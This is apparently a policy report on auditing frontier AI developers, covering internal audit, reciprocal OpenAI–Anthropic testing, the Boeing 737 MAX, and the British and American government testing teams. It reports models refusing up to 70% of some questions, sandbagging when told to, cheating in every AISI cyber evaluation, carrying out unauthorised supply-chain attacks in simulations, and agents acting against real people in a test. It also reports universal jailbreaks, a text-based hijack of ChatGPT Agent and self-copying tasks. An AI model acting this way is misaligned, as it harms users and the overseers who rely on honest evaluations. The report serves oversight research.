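- Model-level audits examine the model's abilities and refusals. They give the most direct evidence of danger, but they are the most expensive and go out of date fastest.
- System-level audits examine what surrounds the model, such as access controls, monitoring and the protection of the weights.
- Governance-level audits examine who makes decisions and on what information. They are the cheapest and stay valid longest, but a company can pass one while its technical defences are failing.

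Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, a credit-reporting company that suffered a large data breach in 2017. It had written policies and risk registers, but attackers got in through known software weaknesses that it had not repaired. The police tip in Philadelphia would fall under a system-level audit. The model's behaviour was a problem, and so was the fact that nobody noticed it for ten weeks.

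A company can staff its audit function with its own employees, hire an outside firm or combine the two. Employees know the company and can see secret material without taking it off the premises, but outsiders may not believe them. An outside firm looks more independent, but it needs access to those secrets and may hope to sell the company other services. Gomez and colleagues prefer a chief audit executive inside the company who brings in specialists as needed. They point to METR's review of Anthropic's 2025 report on the risk of its models sabotaging the company's work. METR relied mainly on the company's written answers, interviews and a checklist, and did not inspect all the sensitive evidence. This protected the company's secrets, but it also meant that METR's conclusions depended on the quality of the answers it received.

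Audit frequency is the hardest part to adapt. A safety team works to the release schedule, whereas internal auditors in other industries typically return to a high-risk area once a year. Gomez and colleagues put the gap between major model releases at about 110 days, so an annual audit could miss two or three of them. Anthropic published system cards for new models in both June and July 2026. Yearly audits may be enough for governance, which changes slowly. For other areas, Gomez and colleagues suggest extra audits after serious incidents, continuous automated checks on things like access logs, and quick reviews lasting six to eight weeks when something unexpected happens, though even six weeks is a long time if the company wants to release the model in two.

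These proposals come from auditing standards and experience in other industries, and Gomez and colleagues do not report testing them at an AI developer. In December 2025, they found little evidence that internal or external checks covered the governance of a whole AI company. The internal safety teams that six companies have promised under the White House accord would fill this gap only if they reported to the board and took no part in the work they checked.

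Internal audit would make it harder for executives to fool the board. It protects the public much less, because the board also wants the company to succeed, a founder may dominate it, and it can keep the auditors' reports private. A government could reasonably require internal audit without accepting its findings as a substitute for an outside check.

### Testing a competitor's models

In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's publicly available models. Each company used tests it had developed for its own models, with some of the usual safeguards turned off. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models* lists what they looked for, including flattery of users, attempts by a model to preserve itself, help with misuse, and abilities that could undermine safety tests or human oversight.

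*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* reports that Anthropic found no extreme misalignment in any of the models. OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering, did better than Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4 on most measures. OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini did worse than comparable Claude models, particularly in their willingness to help with harmful requests. VentureBeat reported that both companies found that reasoning models resisted attempts to get around their safeguards, while general chat models such as GPT-4.1 were easier to misuse. OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 without a system card a few months earlier.

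When OpenAI tested Claude models on questions designed to elicit made-up facts, the models refused to answer up to 70% of the time. As a result, they made fewer mistakes but were also less useful.

Competitors can find real faults in each other's models, and Anthropic was willing to publish a result in which OpenAI's model beat its own. Competitors already have the skills, the computing power and plenty of tests, and they have a motive to look hard that a developer testing its own model may lack.

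Competing developers would still make poor auditors of each other. When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models, the models were already on sale, so the results could not affect the decision to release them. Neither company inspected the other's security or governance, and neither would want to let its main competitor do so. Two companies that test each other every year might also go easy on each other, since each could answer a harsh report with one of its own. Access would also depend on relations between the companies. In August 2025, Wired reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude over an alleged breach of its terms of service, although Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety tests. Reciprocal testing is a cheap way to find weaknesses in tests and models, and companies should do more of it, but it can't replace an auditor who can inspect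 the rest of the company.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX is the usual example cited against letting companies check themselves. Two of these aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading set off a system called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down.

American law allows the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to delegate certification work to a manufacturer's employees. At Boeing, about 1,500 people could check designs and approve documents on the agency's behalf. Boeing picked and paid them, and a few dozen FAA staff supervised the arrangement. In 2019, the FAA's acting head told the Senate that without delegation, the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion.

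An international panel of aviation regulators found in October 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess it independently, and saw signs that Boeing had put undue pressure on employees acting for the agency. The House transport committee reported in September 2020 that Boeing had withheld important information, including the result of a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation. Official guidance assumed four seconds. The committee also found that some employees who represented the FAA had known of problems and had not passed them on. In January 2021, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about how MCAS worked.

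Boeing had also made MCAS more powerful during development, and the FAA officials who decided what pilots needed to learn did not know this. This is the closest parallel to AI, since a developer can also change a model after an audit without telling the overseer. AI developers also face pressure to keep up with competitors, as Boeing did when it was trying to match a new Airbus.

In other respects the comparison makes oversight of AI look stronger than it is. Boeing's employees applied detailed public standards developed over decades, and the regulator could refuse to certify the aircraft. AI developers mostly write their own standards, and in many countries nobody has to approve a model before its release. The FAA had the legal power to do the work it delegated, whereas most governments have never had the job of certifying AI models.

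The 737 MAX crashes are also weak evidence that delegation always fails. The FAA has relied on manufacturers' employees for generations, while flying has become very safe. Congress kept the system after the crashes, but in December 2020 it passed a law that gave the FAA approval over which employees do the delegated work and set penalties for interfering with those employees.

Gomez and colleagues use the 737 MAX to argue that auditors must watch people at work as well as read their procedures. They describe audits that found Boeing workers were not following documented procedures, and they link this to fatal accidents. But the FAA update they cite dates from 2024, after a panel blew off a 737-9 in flight, an accident that killed no one. Their argument is sound for factories and probably for AI developers, but workers' failure to follow procedures does not explain the two fatal MAX crashes.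 The problems there were the design of MCAS and what Boeing told the regulator.

A government can therefore leave much of the testing to developers, as long as it employs people who understand the tests, can ask for the raw results and will hear about changes. The FAA had some of those people, but too few of them knew how MCAS had changed.

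## Building technical capacity inside government

A government that wants to check AI developers' work itself has to build a team almost from nothing while competing with the developers for staff. Britain has gone furthest with AISI, which calls itself the world's largest and best-funded team working on the risks of advanced AI. AISI's record is the best evidence of what a government can do with its own staff.

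### What a testing team needs

Most of the daily work is engineering. For a cyber test, research engineers have to build an imitation company network, connect the model to it, keep it running for hours or days, and work out whether the model or the network caused a failure. Subject specialists decide what is worth testing, since a virologist, unlike a programmer, knows which laboratory step beginners usually fail. Stein and colleagues found that technical specialists make up 70–90% of the auditing staff where American regulators examine products themselves, as they do with aircraft and medical devices.

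Some staff need security clearance, which makes hiring harder. According to AISI's careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, the ordinary levels of vetting usually require at least two years of recent residence in the UK, and the highest level usually requires at least ten. AI researchers often move between countries, so applying such a rule to everyone would exclude many good candidates. AISI sets the requirement job by job and can hire people of almost any nationality for technical roles. This allows a small cleared group to handle secrets while a larger group builds tools and runs less sensitive tests.

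The team also needs computing power, secure premises and early access to models. Without early access, testers can only find problems that the public already faces. The team needs secure premises because it holds unreleased models and results that could help an attacker, and because tests can go wrong. In July 2026, AI agents in one of AISI's cyber tests took unauthorised action against real people and organisations.

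A well-funded private auditor could buy most of this, but not classified knowledge. If a model proposes an unusual way to make a nerve agent, a university chemist can judge whether the reaction would work, but a defence scientist may also know that a foreign weapons programme tried it and what went wrong. Intelligence agencies similarly know which cyberattack methods hostile states use and which weaknesses in power stations or hospitals remain unrepaired. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) names the National Cyber Security Centre and defence science agencies among the bodies that work closely with AISI. In the United States, Anthropic developed a filter for dangerous nuclear questions in 2025 with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which is responsible for the country's warheads.

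A government can also act on what it learns. If a new model is good at breaking into a common type of industrial controller, officials can warn the companies that use the controller before the model goes on sale. A private auditor bound by a confidentiality contract may be able to tell only the developer.

### The British institute's staff, money and pay

AISI's technical team passed 30 researchers in May 2024. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) lists 66 contributors. The comparison is only a rough guide to the institute's growth, because some contributors may not be employees and many employees may not have worked on the report.

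The British institute has an annual budget of about $80 million and its American counterpart has $10 million, according to an Associated Press report carried as ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The British budget is about £60 million at the exchange rate used in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, which converts £120 million to $161 million. In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for the institute. If that money has to last three years, it will raise the annual budget by about two-thirds.

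The government has made an exception to its usual pay rules to hire engineers. AISI's *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, a job advert from August 2026, lists a range of £65,000 to £145,000. At the top of the range, a "technical allowance" of £70,395 nearly doubles the civil service salary of £74,605. The employer also pays 28.97% of the basic salary into a pension, about £21,600 a year at that level.

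AISI's top salary is about $195,000. That is high for a civil servant, but leading American developers pay experienced researchers far more and often add company shares. AISI competes by offering what a developer cannot, including access to unreleased models from several rival companies and freedom from "product pressure". This has attracted eminent people, though some did not stay long. Geoffrey Irving and Yarin Gal's endorsements are still on the careers page, which now describes them as the former chief scientist and a former research director. A team of this size can survive the loss of two leaders, but it would struggle if its engineers kept leaving just as they had learned the work.

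### What the tests have shown

By December 2025 AISI had studied more than 30 frontier systems. Its Trends Report combines two years of results, including these:

| What AISI tested | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber tasks suited to somebody with less than a year's experience | Just over 10% success in early 2024 | 50% in 2025 |
| Software tasks that would take a person more than an hour | Under 5% success in late 2023 | Over 40% in mid-2025 |
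| Simplified versions of the steps a model would need to copy itself elsewhere | 5% success in 2023 | 60% in 2025 |
| Open-ended biology questions | Below PhD-level experts in 2022 | Up to 60% above them in 2025 |

The biology result is less dramatic than it sounds. Experts scored only 38% on AISI's deliberately hard questions, so a model that did 60% better scored about 61%. The practical results are more worrying. Models were up to 90% better than experts at helping someone work out why a laboratory experiment had failed, help that used to require an experienced colleague.

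Safeguards had also improved. AISI compared two models released six months apart, and its experts needed 40 times as much effort to get past the newer one's safeguards for some kinds of harmful request. But they found weaknesses in every system they tested. They also found that models could sometimes deliberately underperform when told to, though there was no evidence yet of models doing so unprompted.

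AISI has published several less reassuring results since then. In July 2026 it reported that models cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so a raw score may not show that a model solved the problem as intended. In September it found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Such attacks plant malicious code in software that other people rely on. AISI found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. A government that finds a dangerous ability in a closed model may therefore have only about half a year before anybody can download a model with the same ability.

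The Trends Report is much less useful for judging a particular company. AISI combined its results to show general trends, did not set out to compare developers, and withheld the details of its most dangerous tests. AISI has published separate findings on some models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, but those mostly concern cyberattacks.

### Flaws found in developers' products

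Government testers also look for specific faults that developers can fix. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025), written by AISI's director, reports that the institute's work with OpenAI and Anthropic on biological safeguards revealed dozens of vulnerabilities. Some were new universal jailbreaks, which get past a model's refusals on many different questions. A separate exercise with Grey Swan, a security company, found 62,000 vulnerabilities in AI agents, though many are probably variations on the same weaknesses.

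The American testers at CAISI made their best-known find of 2025 in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. OpenAI said that September that they had found two security flaws, which its engineers had at first thought useless to an attacker. CAISI combined the flaws with a trick that hijacks the agent through text it reads, and the combined attack worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

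An outsider with unusual skills can find this sort of fault after the company has dismissed it. Finding this one took people who understood both conventional hacking and language models and had a reason to keep trying.

Much less has been published about the repair of vulnerabilities than about their discovery. Beaumont writes that AISI "helped fix" critical vulnerabilities but does not say how many. Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister at the science department, told Parliament in March 2026 that AISI had identified "a large number" of vulnerabilities, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The share that developers repaired would be a better measure of the institute's value than the number it found. AISI could publish that share, and the typical time to repair, without telling attackers anything useful.

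### How cheap tests understate ability

In 2026, AISI found that many cyber tests, including its own, had been stopping too early. Models read and write text in small pieces called tokens, and testers usually limit how many a model may use in each attempt. This keeps costs down and makes results easier to compare. The limit did little harm when models tended to get stuck early, but newer models make good use of additional tokens.

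AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March 2026, describes tests run with Irregular, a security company. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after it raised the limit from 10 million tokens per attempt to its maximum of 50 million. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might succeed 30% of the time with 50 million. That difference could determine whether a model crosses a developer's danger threshold.

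AISI extended the work to other subjects in *More compute, more capability*, published on 3 July (MLex, *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns*, 2026). One of its measures is the time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes 80% of the time. Raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million lengthened the best current models' horizon on cyber tasks from roughly two hours to 14.

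A model needs thousands of tokens for a task that would take a person a minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. The Last Ones, one of AISI's simulated attacks, would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a limit below 30 million tokens. An auditor who had stopped at 10 million would have reported that no model could complete the attack.

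Newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones, so a low token limit can make them look closer in ability than they are, and it makes progress look slower. For models released over the previous year, AISI's estimate of progress was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million.

The benefit of larger computing limits varies by benchmark. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports tests of up to 12 models on seven benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine and cybersecurity. Larger limits helped a lot on several of them, but on HealthBench, a set of medical questions, every model AISI tested stopped improving within its usual limit. AISI thinks extra computing helps most where a model can check its own work, for example by running a program or trying an attack. METR's results also suggest that the gains may not continue for all software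 tasks.

This finding makes evaluations more expensive for auditors. AISI's success rates rose by about the same amount each time the limit doubled, so each further gain costs twice as much as the last. A single attempt at the 50-million limit still cost only about $10 on average and never more than $60, but a proper evaluation needs many tasks and several attempts at each. AISI's July analysis included 78 cyber tasks, and the Trends Report generally repeated each task ten times. At $10 an attempt, running 78 tasks ten times each would cost $7,800 for one model.

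Longer tasks cost more to test. Some models have used as many as a billion tokens to rebuild a large piece of software. If 50 million tokens cost $60, a billion would cost $1,200. Running 50 tasks of that length ten times each would cost $600,000 per model, and testing 20 models a year would cost $12 million, which is more than CAISI's whole budget.

Falling prices and more efficient testing will reduce the cost of evaluations. AISI has released a tool, optstop, that ends a series of attempts once the result is clear, and it is trying to predict the results of expensive tests from cheaper runs. Developers can also provide free computing. According to the Treasury, OpenAI and Anthropic have offered up to £200 million in model credits to a new British laboratory for biological security, which is more than the government's latest addition to AISI's budget. A government that relied on such gifts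 for its testing would need to be sure it could continue without them.

Any audit report should state the limit used in testing and whether the model was still improving when it reached that limit. If it was, the score is a minimum, and a developer should not use it as proof that the model falls below a threshold.

### The American and European teams

The United States is home to most of the leading developers but spends far less than Britain on its main civilian testing centre, CAISI. The centre's $10 million a year has to cover both evaluations of new models and technical work on standards. It can still do useful work. In July 2026 it and Britain's AISI tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found it behind the leading closed American models on cyber tasks. But ABC News reported that by November the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. OpenAI had already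 asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support.

Some of the American government's testing happens outside CAISI, so CAISI's budget understates what the government spends on testing, perhaps by a lot. In an October 2024 memorandum, President Biden told the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications and protects secret government networks, to build up classified testing of how far AI models could help with cyberattacks. He gave the Department of Energy the equivalent job for nuclear and radiological weapons. These agencies have the secret knowledge that CAISI lacks, but the NSA's staffing and budget are classified, so outsiders can't judge how much testing it does.

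The European AI Office supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, so it needs people to write guidance, read companies' documents and handle legal cases as well as test models. The European Commission put the office's staff at more than 125 in 2025, including lawyers, economists and policy specialists. That figure isn't directly comparable with AISI's number of researchers, because a large office can still have a small testing team.

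### Estimating staff from other industries

Stein and colleagues estimated how many people a public auditor of AI would need, based on regulators in other industries. They scaled each regulator's auditing staff to the size of the US AI industry, which they put at $25 billion in 2024. For example, if a regulator has 1,000 auditors for a $100 billion industry, the same ratio gives 250 auditors for AI.

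The last column below repeats their calculation with revenue of $100 billion. This round number is illustrative but not far-fetched, since OpenAI alone put its annualised revenue above $20 billion at the end of 2025.

| Regulated field (US) | Actual auditing staff | Scaled to $25 billion | Scaled to $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear plant cybersecurity | 40 | 1,250–2,000 | 5,000–8,000 |
| Aviation | 1,800 | 600–900 | 2,400–3,600 |
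| Medical devices | 1,200 | 100–200 | 400–800 |
| Securities ratings | 30 | Under 30 | Under 120 |

Stein and colleagues concluded that a jurisdiction like the US would need hundreds of auditing staff if AI stayed as critical and concentrated as they assumed. Comparisons with aviation and medical devices both support that estimate at $25 billion. The comparison with nuclear cybersecurity gives a much higher figure, but only because the calculation scales up a team of 40 to as many as 2,000 people.

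At $100 billion in revenue, the aviation ratio implies more staff than the aviation regulator employs on this work. At $250 billion, it implies 6,000 to 9,000, even if the models haven't changed. If twice as many businesses subscribe to the same model, the developer's revenue may double, but one bioweapons test still covers all of them. The method can also greatly underestimate the staff needed. A company that gives away a powerful open-weight model may earn nothing from it, and by this method the model would need no auditors.

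Stein and colleagues call their estimate a first approximation and acknowledge that the size of the industry doesn't necessarily match the demand for audits. Their figure of "hundreds" may well be right, but revenue is a poor basis for estimating it.

### Estimating staff from the work

A better estimate uses the number of models, the number of threats to test in each, the number of testers per threat and the length of a test. Stein and colleagues suggest up to a dozen auditors for a single threat where the work is sensitive. The central case below assumes six developers, each with a gap of about 110 days between major releases, as Gomez and colleagues reported. That gives 20 models a year.

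The other inputs are assumptions. Each tester spends 22 weeks a year on live tests and the rest of the time building new ones, training and taking leave. For every two testers there is one other employee, such as a manager, security officer or engineer who runs the computers.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models tested in depth each year | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| Threats per model | 4 | 5 | 6 |
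| Testers per threat | 6 | 12 | 12 |
| Weeks per test | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Total weeks of testers' time | 720 | 4,800 | 17,280 |
| Testers | 33 | 218 | 785 |
| All staff | About 50 | About 330 | About 1,180 |

The range is wide because the inputs are multiplied together, but it still shows what a government would have to decide, including how many models to test fully. Halving that number halves the staff needed, so a quick first test to pick out the models that need more attention could save a great deal of money. AISI has studied more than 30 systems in about two years, or roughly 15 a year, though not all in the same depth.

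Averages also understate the demand for testers in the busiest weeks. If three developers released models in the same month, the central case would require 180 of the 218 testers at once. The government would have to stop most of its other work, borrow outside specialists or ask a developer to wait.

If each employee costs £150,000 a year, including pension and office space, 330 people would cost about £50 million. AISI's existing budget would just about cover that, with little left for computing, and the new money would cover it fairly comfortably. CAISI's $10 million would pay for about 50 people and no computing. AI tools, which AISI's staff already use, may reduce the number of testers needed, but people still have to notice when an automated test has gone wrong.

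### Whether government can keep up

Brundage and colleagues doubt that most governments can hire enough experts or adapt quickly enough to new models. Britain is the best test of that claim, and it has done better on hiring and skill than the claim would suggest. The technical team at Britain's AISI grew from nothing to more than 30 researchers within about a year, and developers have continued to give it early access to their models. A minister told the House of Lords in June 2026 that AISI was one of "only a handful of organisations" with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

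AISI has also adapted quickly for a government body. In March 2026 it published evidence that standard tests were missing a change in how models use extra tokens, which it traces to November 2025. But in its first Trends Report, published between those dates, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could manage was doubling about every eight months. It has since estimated 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, even with the lower token limit. AISI had called the earlier figure an upper bound, so it was not exactly a mistake, but a minister who planned around eight months would have found within half a year that progress was faster than expected.

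A more serious problem is that AISI cannot make companies act on its test results. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the cross-party Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee of MPs, praises AISI's work but says it depends on voluntary cooperation. Companies do not have to show AISI new models, tell it about incidents or act when it disagrees with their own assessment. Most leading developers are in the United States and China, beyond the reach of British law. Another MP, Anneliese Dodds, complained that AISI's testing had not prevented the chatbot Grok from producing more than 3 million sexualised images, as Westminster Brief records. The minister replied that existing law already made some of those cases illegal. More engineers would not have closed the gap Dodds found, because AISI has no power to stop a release.

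Governments may also find it harder to keep up. On 29 November 2026, AISI wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) includes the passage that Burnham read to MPs. AISI also said that current safety methods had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable proof they would work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). These problems would affect private auditors and developers too, so they give little reason to prefer a private tester to a public one, though they are a reason to doubt anybody who promises certainty.

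Britain has shown that a government can build the expertise to audit frontier models by paying more than the usual civil service rates and giving researchers work they can't do elsewhere. The American centre has also found flaws that a leading developer had missed or dismissed, on a budget smaller than the central estimate above. Its difficulties come more from having little money and stability than from any inability to do the work.

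Most other countries will not spend £60 million a year on this, but they can share the testing with partners and employ a small team that understands the results. AISI has agreements with Australia and Germany, publishes much of its software, and belongs to an international network that works on common methods. A country that relies on a partner's tests will usually have to accept the partner's choice of models and threats, so its own team should at least be able to repeat a test and ask for one that the partner left out.

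## Keeping a government auditor independent

A government evaluator earns nothing when a model goes on sale, and voters can punish ministers who called a dangerous model safe. These are good reasons to trust it more than an auditor paid by the developer. But the government has other interests in the same companies. It buys their models for its offices and armed forces, and it wants its own country's developers to beat foreign ones. It can classify an embarrassing result. After an election, new ministers may also want something different from the same staff.

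A private auditor's bias usually favours the client, but a government's can go either way. A minister who hopes a company will build a data centre may prefer a mild report, while a defence ministry in a contract dispute with that company may prefer a harsh one.

CAISI, the American testing centre, has had a promotional role as well as a testing one since 2025. The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* announced that CAISI would replace the AI Safety Institute and called the new centre "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science". Stanciuc (2026), in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, considered the change more than cosmetic. Developers take part voluntarily, so CAISI needs their cooperation, and they may cooperate more readily with an agency that wants them to succeed. But this dependence also gives CAISI's staff a reason to be careful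 about what they publish.

### What happened to CAISI in 2026

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, to lead CAISI, but he lasted only four days. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the White House forced him out, and accounts attributed this partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. The department then appointed Chris Fall, praising his "scientific leadership" in a statement quoted in The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026).

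In early May, Fall was promoting expanded testing agreements with developers, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The same month, the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and gave no explanation.

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on testing the cyber abilities of advanced models. It gave the main job to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks, and only a consultative role to the Commerce Department. A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that officials, including Sean Cairncross, the White House's National Cyber Director, had told CAISI to stop publishing its model reviews while the government put the order into effect.

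Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the Journal's account of the reasons. Officials were increasingly worried that people could use models such as Anthropic's Mythos to carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston did not address the halt directly, but said many agencies were contributing to Trump's AI agenda.

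The security concern is reasonable, because a detailed account of how a model broke into a network could help somebody repeat the attack. Britain's AISI also withholds such details, but an agency can do this without stopping its reports. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked for roughly this in a letter of 26 June (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He supported the NSA's involvement and asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible".

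After the reported halt, CAISI still published its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), dated 8 July, and a joint study with UK AISI, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), released on 23 July. Both concern Chinese models. If a government publishes reports on foreign models but withholds those on its own companies' models, the public will get a lopsided picture even if every report is accurate. National favouritism does not explain everything, however. According to Khanna (2026), a letter from the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with China, CAISI had also stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. Under Trump's own AI plan, CAISI was supposed to study these.

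The Commerce Department confirmed on 20 July that Fall was resigning after three months. Axios' *Trump AI security agency head resigns* (2026) reports that a department official said the appointment had always been temporary. Khanna's letter, however, cites reports that the White House ousted Fall as well as Burns. Arvind Raman became acting director, three weeks after starting as head of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent agency. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but the post was still vacant in November.

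At the end of September the centre took its new name, CAISSI. On its careers page, updated on 30 September, it described itself as a research unit "reporting directly to the NIST Director". Less than two weeks later, the news website The Information reported that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser.

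An unnamed White House official told Reuters that the centre's leaders were moving because coordination with the Commerce Department had been poor and they needed to be closer to the people making decisions about AI (*US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026). A senior Commerce official also said that six months earlier Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Kratsios to help manage the centre. If so, Cairncross may already have been helping to run CAISI when he told it to stop publishing, even though its website still described a line of command through NIST.

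In November the Associated Press (AP), citing two former government officials who did not want to be named, reported that officials at the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics told the AP that the White House might alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought working closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence, and perhaps more money. ABC News noted that the White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the centre.

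The official explanation has some support. CAISI's technical work had little effect on earlier decisions, and White House officials might now listen to its staff more. No public evidence shows that anybody changed a test result. But outsiders would have little chance of finding out if somebody did, because CAISI has no permanent director, publishes fewer reports and has an informal line to the president's advisers.

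### The unpublished testing framework

In the June order, Trump also called for a framework for reviewing powerful models before release. Developers may give the government access to a model up to 30 days before they release it more widely. An earlier draft allowed 90 days.

The administration finished the framework on 1 August and went through it three days later with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the administration had no plans to release it publicly. Officials classified the benchmarks and the thresholds that determine which models are covered. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) explains that officials also kept the framework itself private, although it was not classified. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft,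 so some of the companies being evaluated knew more about the rules than the public did.

More than 25 organisations, from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the consumer group Public Citizen, asked the White House to publish the framework. The campaign group Protect Democracy requested it under the Freedom of Information Act, along with the names of the participants and the legal authority for the reviews. It sued four government bodies on 1 September, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). Protect Democracy (2026) argued in its complaint that the records' value "is measured in weeks", because new models were already under review. CBS News (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September, and the White House does not appear to have released it since.

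If a developer submits a model for testing and releases it a month later, the public can't tell from the launch whether the testers found nothing serious, ran out of time, or objected. A voluntary arrangement seems to allow the developer to release the model even if the testers object.

Without the standard, outsiders also can't tell whether officials treated two companies alike or raised a threshold after an important company's model crossed it. They can't judge the quality of the tests either. AISI found that a low limit on computing power can hide a model's ability to complete an attack, but nobody outside the American process knows what limits its testers use.

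The secrecy also affects competition. Some "trusted partners" get early access to the most powerful models, and Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that neither the public nor much of the industry knew who they were. A security company among them could repair its customers' systems before its rivals had seen the model. Officials also left out of the August preview most smaller and open-source developers, who would have to guess what a review involves.

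The Next Web's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026) gives the best argument for secrecy, which the administration had not made publicly: adversaries could learn from a detailed framework what the government checks and what it misses. A developer that knew the exact threshold might also train its model to score just below it. These are reasons to hide the test questions and perhaps the pass mark, but an attacker would learn very little if the government published who runs the review, which kinds of model it covers, how long it takes, what happens after a bad result and how trusted partners are chosen.

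### When the auditor is also a customer and an opponent

In February 2026 the US Department of Defense designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk". The department wanted to use Claude for "any lawful purpose", but Anthropic had refused to drop contract terms that limited its use for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous lethal weapons.

The department that was fighting Anthropic also came to use its product and help test its models. The NSA, which is part of the department, was using Anthropic's Mythos Preview by April, according to an Axios report repeated by The Daily Signal. In June Trump made the NSA one of the three agencies responsible for the classified cyber tests and let its director decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers.

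The government argues that a supplier's influence over how its model behaves is a security risk. An army would have good reason to worry if a company could change or restrict a system that soldiers were relying on. Anthropic regards its limits as protection against dangerous uses of its technology. In August a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The majority accepted the government's security argument, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

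Both rulings can stand because the designations rest on different laws. Neither settles whether Claude is safe for the public. A model might be safe in a hospital or a school and still be a poor choice for an army that needs full control of it. An evaluator should assess public safety separately from military suitability, which is harder when its own department has taken a side in court.

The dispute also affects how much developers will reveal. A company suing a department has a reason to show that department's testers as little as possible, since an incident report could come up in the lawsuit. Other developers may cooperate more because they have seen what happened to Anthropic. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argues that the fight served as a warning to the industry. Such pressure can get testers more access, but it makes the "voluntary" label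 misleading and gives companies a motive to please the administration in other ways.

A separate decision in June raised similar doubts. The Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, apparently after another company warned about a loophole in the models' safeguards. Allies of the administration denied that the Pentagon dispute was behind it. CAISI seems to have tested the model only days earlier, but Transformer reports that its evaluations had little influence on the outcome, which presidential advisers and business leaders fought over. Because CAISI didn't publish even a short summary of its results, outsiders can't compare the decision with the evidence to judge whether it was a sound security measure or a punishment.

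### The British institute's position

AISI has some of the same conflicts. It belongs to Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which also wants AI companies to grow and invest in the country. Two of the developers it tests have offered the government free computing, and any developer that resents a critical report can refuse to let AISI test its next model.

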